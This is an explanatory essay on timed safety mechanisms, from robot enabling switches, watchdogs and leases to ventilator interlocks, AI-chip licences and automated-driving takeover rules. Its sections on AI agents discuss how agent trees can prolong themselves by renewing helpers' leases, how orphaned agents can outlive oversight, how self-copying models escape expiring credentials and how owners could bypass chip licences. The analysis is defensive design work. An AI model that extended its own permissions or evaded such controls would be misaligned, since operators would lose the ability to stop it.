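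### The three-position switch

A technician programming a robot arm often has to stand within its reach. The hand-held controller for this work, called a teaching pendant, usually has a *three-position enabling switch*. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch half squeezed. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder.

A three-position enabling switch stops the robot when the operator lets go or squeezes harder, because a startled person may do either (IDEC, *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*). The American robot safety standard, quoted in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*, refers to tests in which people reacted to an emergency by releasing an object or by holding on tighter. With a two-position switch, the robot would keep moving if a technician clenched in fright or if it had trapped the technician's hand against the pendant.

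When a clenched hand relaxes, the switch passes back through the middle position. If that allowed movement, the robot would start moving again just as the technician began to recover. To prevent this, the switch described in Banner Engineering's *Safety Enabling Device* keeps its contacts open during the return from a full squeeze. The technician has to let go completely and squeeze again before the robot can move.

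The pedal at Waterfall also had a middle position, and pressing it all the way down would have stopped the train. It failed because the weight of the unconscious driver's legs happened to keep it within the permitted range. An unconscious person's hand normally goes limp, so a hand-held switch is more likely to work.

### Three kinds of watchdog

A frozen program can't report that it has frozen. A *watchdog* is a timer that resets or stops the computer if the program doesn't restart the timer before it runs out. Programmers call restarting it "kicking the dog". Suppose a program must send new settings to a motor every 5 milliseconds. The programmer sets the timer to slightly more than 5 milliseconds and has the loop that sends the settings restart it each time. If the loop sticks, the timer runs out and the computer resets.

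A simple watchdog mostly catches complete stalls. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, from In Compliance Magazine, notes that such a watchdog can't tell whether individual tasks are taking the right amount of time. A simple watchdog can also miss a crash. Analog Devices' *Why would a customer require a windowed watchdog part* gives the example of a processor stuck in a loop that continuously restarts the timer, so the timer never runs out even though the processor is doing nothing useful.

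A *windowed watchdog* also trips when the restart signal comes too early. For the motor program, the window might open 4 milliseconds after the last signal and close at 6. A frozen program misses the window, and a program stuck in a short loop sends its signal before the window opens. But the watchdog doesn't trip if a program runs its steps in the wrong order in the usual time.

A *question-and-answer watchdog* sends the processor a number and requires it to return the result of a set calculation. Unlike a simple pulse, a correct answer shows that the processor can still do arithmetic. In Texas Instruments' *TCAN1465-Q1, TCAN1469-Q1* (2024), the processor must send the answer as four bytes, in the right order and at the right times. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* describes a chip that steps through 255 values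 in a scrambled order, so a stuck processor can't pass by repeating its last answer.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, limits how much fault coverage a designer can claim for each method. According to Analog Devices, which sells watchdog chips, a designer can claim low coverage of faults in the program sequence for a simple watchdog and medium coverage for a windowed one. To claim high coverage, the designer has to check the order of the program's steps as well as their timing.

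### Keeping the watchdog independent

A watchdog inside the processor can fail along with it, for example if both use the same clock and the clock stops. *In Compliance Magazine* recommends a separate clock, a reliable power supply and a separate chip. A runaway program may also change the watchdog's settings or switch it off. Ganssle, in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, advises designers to assume that such code will behave as if it were malicious.

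Ganssle once saw a watchdog reverse its own safety shutdown on a machine that measured the thickness of hot steel with gamma rays. When the machine's software crashed, the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. The company's engineering vice president then put his head in the path of the beam. The crashed program was still executing something, and it caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter. An emergency-stop button latches to prevent this kind of restart, and a watchdog on dangerous equipment should probably latch too.

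On less dangerous equipment, the watchdog's purpose is often to restart the system automatically, but restarting can hide the fault. Ganssle describes a product whose response became noticeably slower in several thousand installed units. An electrical fault was crashing the software up to several thousand times a second. Each time, the watchdog reset the processor and the program carried on without notifying the user. A light or counter that recorded each reset would have exposed the problem in testing.

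Resetting the whole system can also be excessive when only one part has frozen. *In Compliance Magazine* describes a watchdog with two outputs for a system that controls a motor. If the connection to a sensor freezes for 50 milliseconds, the first output resets only that connection. If the main program stays silent for 500 milliseconds, the second resets the whole system.

### Running is not the same as right

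A heartbeat shows only that its sender is running. On a delivery robot, one task might read the cameras, another plan the route, another steer, and a fourth send heartbeats to the supervisor. If the planning task crashes, the fourth can keep sending heartbeats. Ganssle warns that after a crash the only task still running may be the one that restarts the watchdog.

A better design restarts the timer only after every important task has reported finishing. Ganssle describes a method that keeps a running total in base 16. At the start of each cycle, the program sets the total to 5555. At the first checkpoint it adds 1111 and confirms that the total is 6666, and at the second it adds 2222 and confirms 8888. Only then does it restart the timer. A crashed program that jumps into the middle of the cycle will almost certainly have the wrong total, so it halts and the timer runs out.

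This still shows only that the program reached its checkpoints in the right order. If the kerb is a metre too far left on the robot's map, every task can finish on time and the heartbeat can stay normal while the robot drives into the road. Knight Capital's order router was also running smoothly while it sent unwanted orders, so no watchdog would have tripped. Catching such errors takes an independent check on the results, such as a second sensor for the robot.

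### Clementine, 1994

The American spacecraft Clementine mapped the Moon for two months in early 1994 and then left for the asteroid Geographos, which it never reached. NASA and the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory both blame a problem with the onboard computer. According to NASA, the problem made a thruster fire on 7 May until it had used all the propellant.

According to Ganssle's fuller account, the processor encountered a floating-point exception, a type of arithmetic error it had already handled about 3,000 times. This time, the data reaching Earth became garbled and then froze. The processor had apparently locked up and, while in that state, turned on one or more thrusters.

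Clementine's designers foresaw that a thruster might stay on too long and wrote a timeout to shut it off. But the timeout was part of the software, so it stopped working when the software did. The processor also had a hardware watchdog, which the team had decided not to use, over the lead software designer's objections.

That left the controllers on Earth, who had two kinds of reset command. They spent 20 minutes sending software resets, which had no effect, presumably because the frozen software had to carry them out. A hardware reset then restored the processor, but by then the tanks were nearly empty and the spacecraft was spinning at 80 revolutions a minute. Controllers had already used hardware resets about 16 times during the mission to clear such freezes.

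Ganssle thinks a few lines of watchdog code would have saved the mission, but also reports that the software team thought a simple watchdog might not have caught this failure. The watchdog timer would have run out and reset the processor if it had stopped dead, but a processor executing random instructions might have kept restarting the timer by accident. A separate electronic timer on the fuel valves, set to close them after the longest planned burn, should have worked in either case.

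The project's schedule also played a part. The National Academies' *Mission Implementation* says that Clementine flew before its team had written and tested all the software, that the computers crashed many times, and that the work exhausted the operators. The missing watchdog might never have mattered with better-tested software or fresher controllers, but a spacecraft most needs a watchdog when its software is not fully tested and its controllers are tired. Ganssle contrasts Clementine with Mars Pathfinder, whose software also hung. Pathfinder's watchdog kept the mission going while engineers found the fault and sent a correction.

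### Choosing the timeout

The timeout has to be longer than the silences that occur in normal running, and short enough that the system can still reach a safe state within its time budget. Suppose a supervision centre sends a robot one heartbeat a second, and the network loses 1% of them at random, with each loss independent of the others. If *p* is the chance of losing a beat, and the safeguard trips after *n* misses in a row, the average number of beats before a false trip is

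(1 − *p*ⁿ) ÷ (*p*ⁿ × (1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 3, this comes to about 1.01 million beats, or 12 days.

| Misses in a row before tripping | Average time to a false trip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds |
| 2 | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 12 days |
| 4 | 3.2 years |
| 5 | 320 years |

Each additional miss allowed before stopping makes false trips about a hundred times rarer but delays the stop by one second. Going from three misses to five therefore adds two seconds of unsupervised running after a real failure, in which a robot moving at 5 metres per second travels another 10 metres. That looks worthwhile on a quiet pavement, but it would be a poor choice if the robot could reach the road in those 10 metres.

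Needless stops also become more frequent as a fleet grows. In a fleet of 2,000 robots running day and night, a three-miss rule would cause a needless stop about every 8 minutes, and a five-miss rule would cause one about every two months.

### Why bunched losses make the figures worse

The 320-year figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that losses are independent. On a real network, losses tend to come in bursts, so one missing beat makes the next more likely to go missing.

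Suppose the network still loses 1% of beats overall, but after one lost beat the next has a 50% chance of being lost too. The losses now come in runs that average two beats, and a new run starts about every 200 seconds. A quarter of the runs reach three misses, so a three-miss rule causes a false trip about every 13 minutes instead of every 12 days. One run in 16 reaches five misses, so a five-miss rule causes a false trip about every 53 minutes instead of every 320 years.

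Waiting longer also helps much less than before, because each extra miss now halves the number of false trips instead of dividing it by a hundred. Getting back to roughly one false trip in 12 days would require waiting for 13 or 14 misses in a row, and the robot could travel 65 metres in 13 seconds.

An average loss rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a timeout. The engineers need a record of how long the silences last on the routes the robot will use. If a tower block cuts off the signal for ten seconds on every journey, any timeout shorter than that will trigger each time. A second mobile network can fill some of these gaps, but not where the tower obstructs both signals.

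Slowing down in the warning state also helps, because the robot covers less ground while it waits. Many drones respond to a lost link by flying home instead of stopping.

A safeguard that counts only consecutive misses can overlook an unreliable link. A link that drops every second beat loses half its messages but never misses two in a row, so even a two-miss rule would not trip. In Compliance Magazine describes watchdogs that keep a running error count, which lets a system recover from small errors but still trips if they persist. If each miss adds two to the count and each good beat subtracts one, the count on this link rises by one every two beats until the safeguard trips.

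Late heartbeats can be more dangerous than missing ones. A congested network might queue ten beats and deliver them one per second after the supervisor's connection has failed. If the robot accepts them, it runs unsupervised for ten seconds longer than its designers intended. Each beat therefore needs a time stamp, so the robot can reject old ones, or an expiry time, which makes it a simple lease.

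## Permission that expires unless renewed

A *lease* is permission to act that ends at a stated time unless the overseer renews it. A supervision centre might give a delivery robot permission to drive for ten seconds and renew it every three seconds. If the link breaks, the permission expires by itself and the robot stops.

A heartbeat timeout would also stop the robot. But with a lease, both sides know when the permission ends, so the overseer can plan for a machine it can no longer reach. For example, if the server steering the robot goes silent, the centre can wait until that server's lease has expired and then let a spare take over, without both steering at once.

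### The term the holder can count on

Gray and Cheriton developed the method in *Leases* (1989) for workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file can use its copy without checking whether the file has changed. When someone wants to change the file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If a leaseholder has crashed, the server waits for its lease to expire and then makes the change, so a crashed workstation delays everyone else by at most ten seconds.

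The holder can't safely use the whole term, because some of it has gone by the time the grant arrives:

usable term = granted term − (travel time + 2 × processing time) − clock allowance

Processing counts twice because both the sender and the receiver have to handle the message. Suppose the centre grants the robot 10 seconds, the message travels for 0.1 seconds, each end takes 0.02 seconds to process it, and the clocks may disagree by 0.05 seconds:

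10 − (0.1 + 0.04) − 0.05 = 9.81 seconds

With a lease of 0.15 seconds, the result would be negative, so the robot could never move. Gray and Cheriton note that such a short lease is worse than none, because the holder gets no use from it and the server still has to wait for it to expire.

The formula relies on typical delays. If the grant takes 3 seconds to cross a congested network and the robot starts counting when the grant arrives, the robot will drive for nearly 3 seconds too long. Counting from when the robot sent its request is safer, because the centre can't have granted the lease before then.

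A longer lease needs fewer renewals, but a holder that has lost contact can keep acting on it for longer. Gray and Cheriton studied a workstation that read files about 0.86 times a second, so a ten-second lease covered the first read and eight or nine more. They estimated that this cut the checking traffic to a tenth and left the server's total load 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Ten seconds was a good choice for files, but a robot moving at 5 metres per second covers 50 metres in that time, so its designers would probably accept more traffic for a shorter lease.

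### Slow clocks and paused programs

If the holder's clock runs slow or the overseer's runs fast, the holder keeps acting after the overseer considers the permission expired. The opposite errors only make the holder stop early.

The two clocks don't have to show the same time if the overseer sends the lease as a duration, but they must run at nearly the same rate. A clock that runs 1% slow stretches a ten-second lease by a tenth of a second and a 30-day lease by more than seven hours. The allowance for clock error therefore has to grow with the length of the lease.

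A program can also overrun its lease when both clocks are perfect. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that confirms its lease is valid, then freezes while the computer frees unused memory. The lease expires during the pause. When the program resumes, it doesn't check again, so it changes a file that another program now holds the lease on. Such pauses have occasionally lasted several minutes, and the database HBase once had this bug.

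Checking again just before the change doesn't help, because the pause can fall between the second check and the change. A slow network can cause the same problem without a pause. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages took about 90 seconds to arrive, long enough for a valid command to expire on the way.

### Fencing tokens

The remedy is for the resource to check each command. A *fencing token* is a number that goes up every time someone obtains the lease, and the holder attaches it to every command. In Kleppmann's example, one program gets token 33 and freezes. Its lease expires, and a second program gets token 34 and writes to the storage server, which records the number. When the first program resumes and sends a command with token 33, the server rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.

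*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's lock service, which already used such tokens. Adding the check to an existing file server took one extra number in each request and one "if" statement. On the delivery robot, the motor controller would do the check and reject commands from the old steering server once the spare had sent its first command.

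But comparing token numbers doesn't stop a holder whose lease has expired if the spare server never takes over. The motor controller never receives token 34, so it continues to accept 33. To stop the robot in that case, the motor controller has to track when the lease expires or check with the overseer that the token is still current.

When a service can't check tokens, Chubby can wait up to a minute before giving a failed holder's lock to anyone else, so that late messages arrive before the new holder starts work. Burrows calls this method imperfect, and a delay like GitHub's would defeat it. Kleppmann thinks imperfect methods are fine when a failure means repeating a job at a cost of a few cents, but not when it could mean giving a patient the wrong dose of a drug.

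### The laser and the ventilator

Doctors sometimes have to pause a patient's ventilator. *Specification and Verification of Timing Properties in Interoperable Medical Systems* (2020) gives the example of a chest X-ray, which moving lungs would blur. Forgetting to restart the ventilator can be fatal. Wang (2009) quotes an anaesthesia newsletter's account of a 32-year-old woman who died after her anaesthetist forgot to restart it while her gallbladder was being removed. He realised his mistake when he noticed that her heart had slowed severely.

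A computer could send the "pause" and "resume" commands, but a lost "resume" would be as dangerous as a doctor forgetting to restart the ventilator. In *A Lease based Hybrid Design Pattern for Proper-Temporal-Embedding of Wireless CPS Interlocking*, Tan, Wang and colleagues give the ventilator a lease that limits how long it can stay paused. When the lease expires, the ventilator restarts without needing a message.

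The design is for surgery in which a laser cuts the patient's windpipe. Oxygen from the ventilator could make the windpipe catch fire, so the ventilator must pause at least 3 seconds before the laser fires and stay paused for at least 1.5 seconds after the laser stops. The pause must also end before the patient suffocates. "Proper temporal embedding" means that the laser's dangerous period (when it fires) must fit inside the ventilator's (when it is paused), with a margin at each end.

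The laser, the ventilator and a supervising computer communicate by radio, and any message may get lost. When the surgeon wants to cut, the laser sends the supervisor a request, which lapses after 5 seconds without a reply. If the patient's blood oxygen is above 92%, the supervisor offers the ventilator a lease. Once the ventilator accepts, the supervisor approves the laser, and both devices then follow their own timers. Times in the table are in seconds from the ventilator's acceptance and allow up to 3 seconds for the approval to reach the laser.

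| Time (seconds) | Ventilator | Laser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Still ventilating, 3-second countdown to the pause | Waiting for approval |
| 3 | Pauses | In its 10-second countdown to firing |
| 10 to 13 | Paused | Starts firing |
| 30 to 33 | Paused | 20-second lease ends, starts shutting down |
| 31.5 to 34.5 | Paused | Off |
| 38 | 35-second lease ends, 6-second exit begins | Off |
| 44 | Resumes | Off |

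The laser can't fire until at least 7 seconds after the pause begins. The other important condition is that the ventilator's lease must outlast the laser's, even if the approval arrives late:

3 + 35 > 3 + 10 + 20 + 1.5, or 38 > 34.5

If the approval never arrives, the ventilator pauses unnecessarily and resumes at 44 seconds. If the surgeon finishes early, the laser sends a cancellation, and losing that message only lengthens the pause. The supervisor also waits at least 13 seconds before it starts another round.

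Tan and colleagues proved that, in a design with suitable timers, these rules hold no matter how many messages are lost. They also ran the design on three computers standing in for the devices, with a Wi-Fi transmitter causing interference and a volunteer breathing in time with a display. In an hour of trials, the laser "fired" 38 times without breaking a rule, and an expiring lease had to end the firing 8 times. In another hour without leases, there were 7 violations in 23 firings.

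The proof covers lost messages, but not a broken timer or a jammed ventilator. The pause of up to 41 seconds is the same for every patient. The supervisor can cut it short if blood oxygen falls too low, but that command is sent over the same unreliable radio.

In another research group's design, the supervisor contacts each device at regular intervals and sends instructions for several intervals ahead in case contact fails. Both designs satisfied the rules in simulations. Tan and colleagues found that leases worked better when interference was mild or moderate, while regular contact worked better when it was severe.

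### Mines with a fixed life

Some devices get a fixed operating period that cannot be renewed. Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, sets such a period for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, such as an essential battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

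Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could therefore survive the first month, and up to 10 could still be live after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in 1 of every 100 mines that depend on it, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

The battery is a good back-up because it runs down without any mechanism having to work. A mine that needs current to explode becomes inert when the current stops, just as some circuits trip when they lose power. But the 990 or so inert mines still contain explosive, and a farmer can't tell them from the 10 live ones, so someone still has to clear the field. The later Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines for its members, including mines that destroy themselves.

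### Agents whose credentials run out

An operator can make an AI agent's credentials short-lived. OAuth, a common standard for granting access, lets an operator issue an access token that lasts a few minutes and a separate refresh token for obtaining the next one. The operator can end the agent's access by refusing the next refresh request.

Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting whoever issued it, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. With 15-minute tokens, an agent that takes two actions a second could take up to 1,800 actions after its token is cancelled. One-minute tokens would cut this to 120 but require 15 times as many renewals.

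If software renews the token automatically, an agent could keep working for months after everyone has forgotten it. Reid and colleagues recommend a lifespan limit for orphaned agents, which would prevent this if only a person could extend the limit.

Time limits can add up when agents start other agents. Suppose each agent in the four-level tree of 40 agents from the discussion of recursive shutdown renews its own helpers' ten-minute leases. If the operator stops renewing the top agent's lease, that agent can run for ten more minutes and renew its helpers' leases just before it stops. Each level below can do the same, so the bottom level may keep running for 40 minutes. If no helper's lease can end later than its parent's, the whole tree stops within ten minutes.

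Expiring credentials also help when a company's agents work on other companies' systems, because a service that checks the expiry date can reject an expired token without waiting for a stop command.

Expiring permissions can't stop an agent that no longer needs them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A copy on a stolen computer would lose access to the company's e-mail when its token expired, but it would keep running.

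### Licences for AI chips

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed limiting computation itself with AI chips that would need a valid operating licence to run. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS says they would need strengthening to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

In 2024, Petrie described a version that would need only a firmware update. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 chip already had the necessary features, such as checking that its firmware is genuine and blocking a return to older versions. An owner with the right equipment could still tamper with the hardware, though doing so to thousands of chips would be difficult.

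In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, so that disabling one leaves the others in place. Each block generates a random number, and a licensing body signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The block checks the signature before it lets the chip work. Each renewal uses a new number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The blocks would need only standard circuit components, but they would have to be built into new chips, and someone would have to create the licensing body.

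The owner of a chip also has a reason to slow down the clock that measures the licence. *T-Lease* (2021) deals with a similar attacker, who has full control of a computer's software. It keeps the timer in a protected part of an Intel processor and detects changes in the clock's speed. It combines the lease check and the action into one indivisible step, so the lease can't expire between them, as it did for Kleppmann's paused program. In most tests this added no more than 5% overhead. A chip could also count calculations instead of seconds, so that slowing the clock wouldn't give the owner any more use of it.

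A more basic objection is that whoever renews the licences gains power over every user. The licensing body could shut down a rival or a whole country, and someone who stole its key could license anyone. In August 2025 Nvidia argued against kill switches in chips, saying they would help hackers and hostile actors and damage trust in American technology.

CNAS says controls on chips don't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, which addresses the worry about spying better than the worry about power. Dividing the authority to sign licences would do more to address the worry about power. If five bodies hold keys and any three can issue a licence, no single body can license a dangerous user or shut down a legitimate one. Requiring four signatures would make improper licences harder to obtain, but any two bodies could then block everyone. No arrangement removes the worry about power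 entirely, because licences are a safeguard only if someone can refuse them.

Another difficulty is getting the mechanism onto all the relevant hardware. Axios reports that CNAS wants countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate so that all such chips carry it. Even then, chips sold earlier would lack it, as would the ordinary computers that a self-copying model might run on.

### When the renewal service fails

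If the renewal service breaks down, every holder loses its permission, including those doing nothing wrong. Firefox only runs add-ons that its maker, Mozilla, has signed. In May 2019 a certificate behind those signatures expired, and browsers around the world switched off nearly all their add-ons. This disabled a safeguard called NoScript, which users of the privacy-focused Tor Browser relied on to block dangerous scripts.

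Chubby reduces this risk with spare servers and a grace period. Its main server can have 90,000 programs connected to it and normally extends their leases by 12 seconds at a time. If it fails, the spares usually elect a replacement within a few seconds, though Burrows saw elections take as long as 30. If a program's lease runs out before the replacement is ready, the program pauses its requests to Chubby for up to 45 more seconds and carries on if the new server answers. The grace period suits programs that can safely wait, but it would not suit a system that can't, such as a robot halfway across a road.

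A longer lease also helps, provided that holders renew well before the end:

longest harmless outage = term − time between renewals

A robot with a ten-second lease that it renews every three seconds can keep working through a seven-second outage. A chip with a 30-day licence that it renews daily can keep working through a 29-day outage, which is long enough to repair almost any server. But if the licensing body discovers that the chip's owner is training a dangerous model, it may have to wait 30 days for the licence to expire.

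## Countdowns that wait for a person

Some systems ask a person about one particular action and start a countdown. If the person doesn't answer in time, the system follows a rule its designers chose in advance. For example, when a phone with crash detection senses a violent impact, it sounds an alarm, then calls emergency services unless the owner cancels within about 20 seconds.

### From approval to veto

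In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the human does the whole job, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the wording in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At their level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a *veto window*, "a restricted time to veto" the action before the computer goes ahead.

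In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer informed the human in plenty of time to stop the action. A restricted time, by contrast, may be too short to be useful.

Levels 5 and 6 can involve the same person, screen and two buttons, but if nobody presses either button, the computer does nothing at level 5 and acts at level 6. The definition of level 5 sets no deadline, but a request usually can't wait forever, so designers often add one and treat no response as a refusal.

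### Which default is better

Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a shop and has to ask a reviewer before it pays a large one. Let *q* be the probability that a refund is harmful, for example because the customer is a fraudster. A harmful refund costs *H*, and a proper one brings a benefit *B*. The reviewer answers in time with probability *r* and, for now, never makes a mistake. The average value of each request is then:

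going ahead on silence: (1 − *q*)*B* − (1 − *r*)*qH*

stopping on silence: *r*(1 − *q*)*B*

If silence means "go ahead", every proper refund goes through, along with any harmful ones that the reviewer doesn't reach. If silence means "stop", no harmful refund goes through, but the shop loses the benefit of the proper ones that the reviewer doesn't reach. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of going ahead:

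(1 − *r*) × [(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*]

The first factor is never negative, so the sign depends on the bracket. Going ahead is better exactly when (1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*, or equivalently when *q* < *B*/(*B* + *H*). The response rate *r* doesn't affect which default is better, only how much the choice matters. If the reviewer always answers, the default is never used.

If a proper refund is worth $10 to the shop and a harmful one costs it $2,000, going ahead on silence breaks even when *q* is about 0.5%. The table shows the advantage of doing so across 1,000 requests.

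| Share of requests that are harmful | Reviewer answers 90% in time | Reviewer answers 50% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $799 | $3,995 |
| 0.5% | −$5 | −$25 |
| 1% | −$1,010 | −$5,050 |

If a shop doesn't know whether its agent goes wrong once in a hundred times or once in a thousand, it can't tell which default to use. Hiring more reviewers would reduce the harm from choosing the wrong default, but the shop still wouldn't know which one was right.

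The phone is a much easier case. A false call wastes a dispatcher's time, while a real one may save a life. If the benefit of a real call is 100 times the harm of a false one, calling when no one responds is better unless more than about 99% of unanswered alarms are false.

Doing nothing can also cause harm, and the formula accounts for this if *B* includes the harm that the action prevents. For a robot halfway across a road, the benefit of moving on includes avoiding being hit by a lorry.

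### When reviewers err or tire

Real reviewers approve some harmful requests and block some proper ones. If they make these mistakes equally often under both defaults, the comparison between the defaults doesn't change, because an answered request has the same result under either. But the mistakes do affect whether asking a reviewer is worthwhile.

In the shop with a harmful rate of 0.1%, suppose a refund goes ahead if the reviewer doesn't answer. If the reviewer misses 30% of harmful refunds and wrongly blocks 2% of proper ones, each answer prevents $1.40 of harm on average and loses 20 cents of benefit, so the shop gains $1.20 before paying the reviewer. If the reviewer gets tired and misses 90%, each answer prevents only 20 cents of harm, and the shop gains nothing.

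The response rate matters when harmful requests are less likely to get an answer than proper ones. At a harmful rate of 0.4%, going ahead on silence looks slightly better, since proper refunds are worth $9.96 per request and harmful ones cost $8.00. But suspicious refunds take longer to judge. If the reviewer answers 90% of proper requests in time and only 80% of harmful ones, the unanswered proper refunds are worth $1.00 per request and the unanswered harmful ones cost $1.60, so stopping becomes better. The bias is reversed in crash detection, where a driver who has merely dropped the phone will usually cancel the call, so a crash is more likely to be real when nobody responds.

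The default can also change how reviewers behave. When silence blocks the work, somebody is waiting for an answer and will complain. When the work goes ahead anyway, the reviewer can ignore the request without consequence, at least for a while. Suppose, again at 0.4%, that reviewers answer 90% of requests when silence means "stop" but only 50% when it means "go ahead". Stopping on silence then forgoes $1.00 of benefit per request, while going ahead on silence allows $4.00 of harm per request.

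Attackers can also choose when to act. A fraudster who can trigger hundreds of requests at three in the morning will get most of them past a veto window. If the system instead blocks requests that no one answers, the same flood delays honest customers, but the fraudster gets no money.

### One second in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

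Uber programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking. The delay was meant to prevent hard braking for false alarms by giving the software time to check the hazard and the operator in the driving seat time to take over. But the car gave the operator no warning during that second. When the second was over, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because Uber allowed hard braking only for collisions the car could still avoid. The operator, who had been looking down, looked up about a second before the impact.

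Hardly anyone can take over a car within a second of an alarm, and this operator had no alarm. The chance of a response was therefore close to zero, and the outcome depended almost entirely on the default. Waiting for a person used up most of the remaining braking time with almost no benefit.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a longer countdown for cars with automated lane keeping. These cars drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. When the car can't continue, it issues a *takeover request*, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

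| Time since the request | What the car does if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving, and shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the request more insistent |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts its own stop, with the hazard lights on |

The regulation requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds for the driver before it begins to stop. A driver who needs 12 seconds can still take over while the car is braking. People often describe the rule as a deadline for the driver. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), for instance, describes it as a requirement to take over within 10 seconds.

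After a severe failure, such as the loss of its power supply or brakes, the car may begin stopping immediately instead of waiting. The manufacturer has to declare in advance which failures count. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, with full braking force if necessary. Uber's car, by contrast, paused when a collision was imminent.

If a handover is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal maximum for such a stop, takes another 163 metres. The car must therefore make the request at least about 520 metres before the exit, or nearly 690 if it brakes half as hard.

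The car also has to monitor the driver before it needs any help. It makes a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, each within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it makes a takeover request.

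A driver who faints just after blinking could therefore go 30 seconds without a warning, then 15 seconds with one, and then 10 or more with a takeover request. At 130 km/h, a car covers about two kilometres in 55 seconds. The car is still steering and keeping its distance during this time, so the delay is less alarming than it would be on a train with an unconscious driver.

### How long drivers take

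Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 experiments in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. Experiments with slower averages also had more variation between drivers.

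Many of those experiments put an obstacle in the driver's path, which tends to produce fast reactions. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeover requests without an emergency, using 26 drivers in a motorway simulator at 70 mph who could take over when they were ready. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. The slowest response, about 26 seconds, came from a driver who had only been watching the road.

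The Department for Transport study tested the ten-second rule more directly. In simulators at two universities, 97 people each completed eight drives. During the drives they watched videos, played Tetris, read magazines, did puzzles, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn, using cotton balls. After two to four minutes, a beep and a visual alert prompted them to take over. They had 30 seconds to do so, and nobody had told them about the ten-second rule.

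Many drivers took over quickly, but some needed more than ten seconds. A few of the delays had mundane causes, such as putting the lid back on a pen. Some slow drivers were being careful, since they had been told to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe to do so. A driver who knew that the car would soon start braking might have hurried.

Fast takeovers were not always good. People using phones tended to take over quickly, but they often kept using the phone after they started driving. Few participants in any group checked their mirrors. If takeovers were timed only until a hand touched the wheel, all of these would count as successes. At one of the universities, participants didn't have to touch the wheel. They said "Ready to drive" and a researcher handed over control, so the times from the two sites are not quite comparable.

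Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, report that earlier studies suggested about 7 seconds is enough for a safe takeover. They think 10 seconds is often enough for a driver doing something undemanding, but perhaps not for one who is deeply distracted or on a complicated road. They found no generally accepted threshold, and they recommend criteria that adapt to the driver and the situation. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes two studies of this kind of adaptation, with 37 and 29 participants. The researchers varied the timing of the takeover request and the position of the visual warning, in traffic of differing complexity and with drivers doing different tasks.

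The slowest drivers matter more than the average when setting the countdown. Suppose 100,000 cars each make one takeover request a day, and one driver in twenty takes longer than 10 seconds to respond. If every car starts braking as soon as the rule allows, at 10 seconds, 5,000 of them would begin to stop on motorways every day, even though the average driver responds in time. Waiting 15 seconds would reduce that number, but a car that has lost a sensor would then drive another 5 seconds without it.

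### Checking that the driver is ready

In June 2026 the UN forum adopted its broader rules for automated driving. These cover cars that need a *fallback user*, a person who must take over on request, and cars that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a car that needs a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

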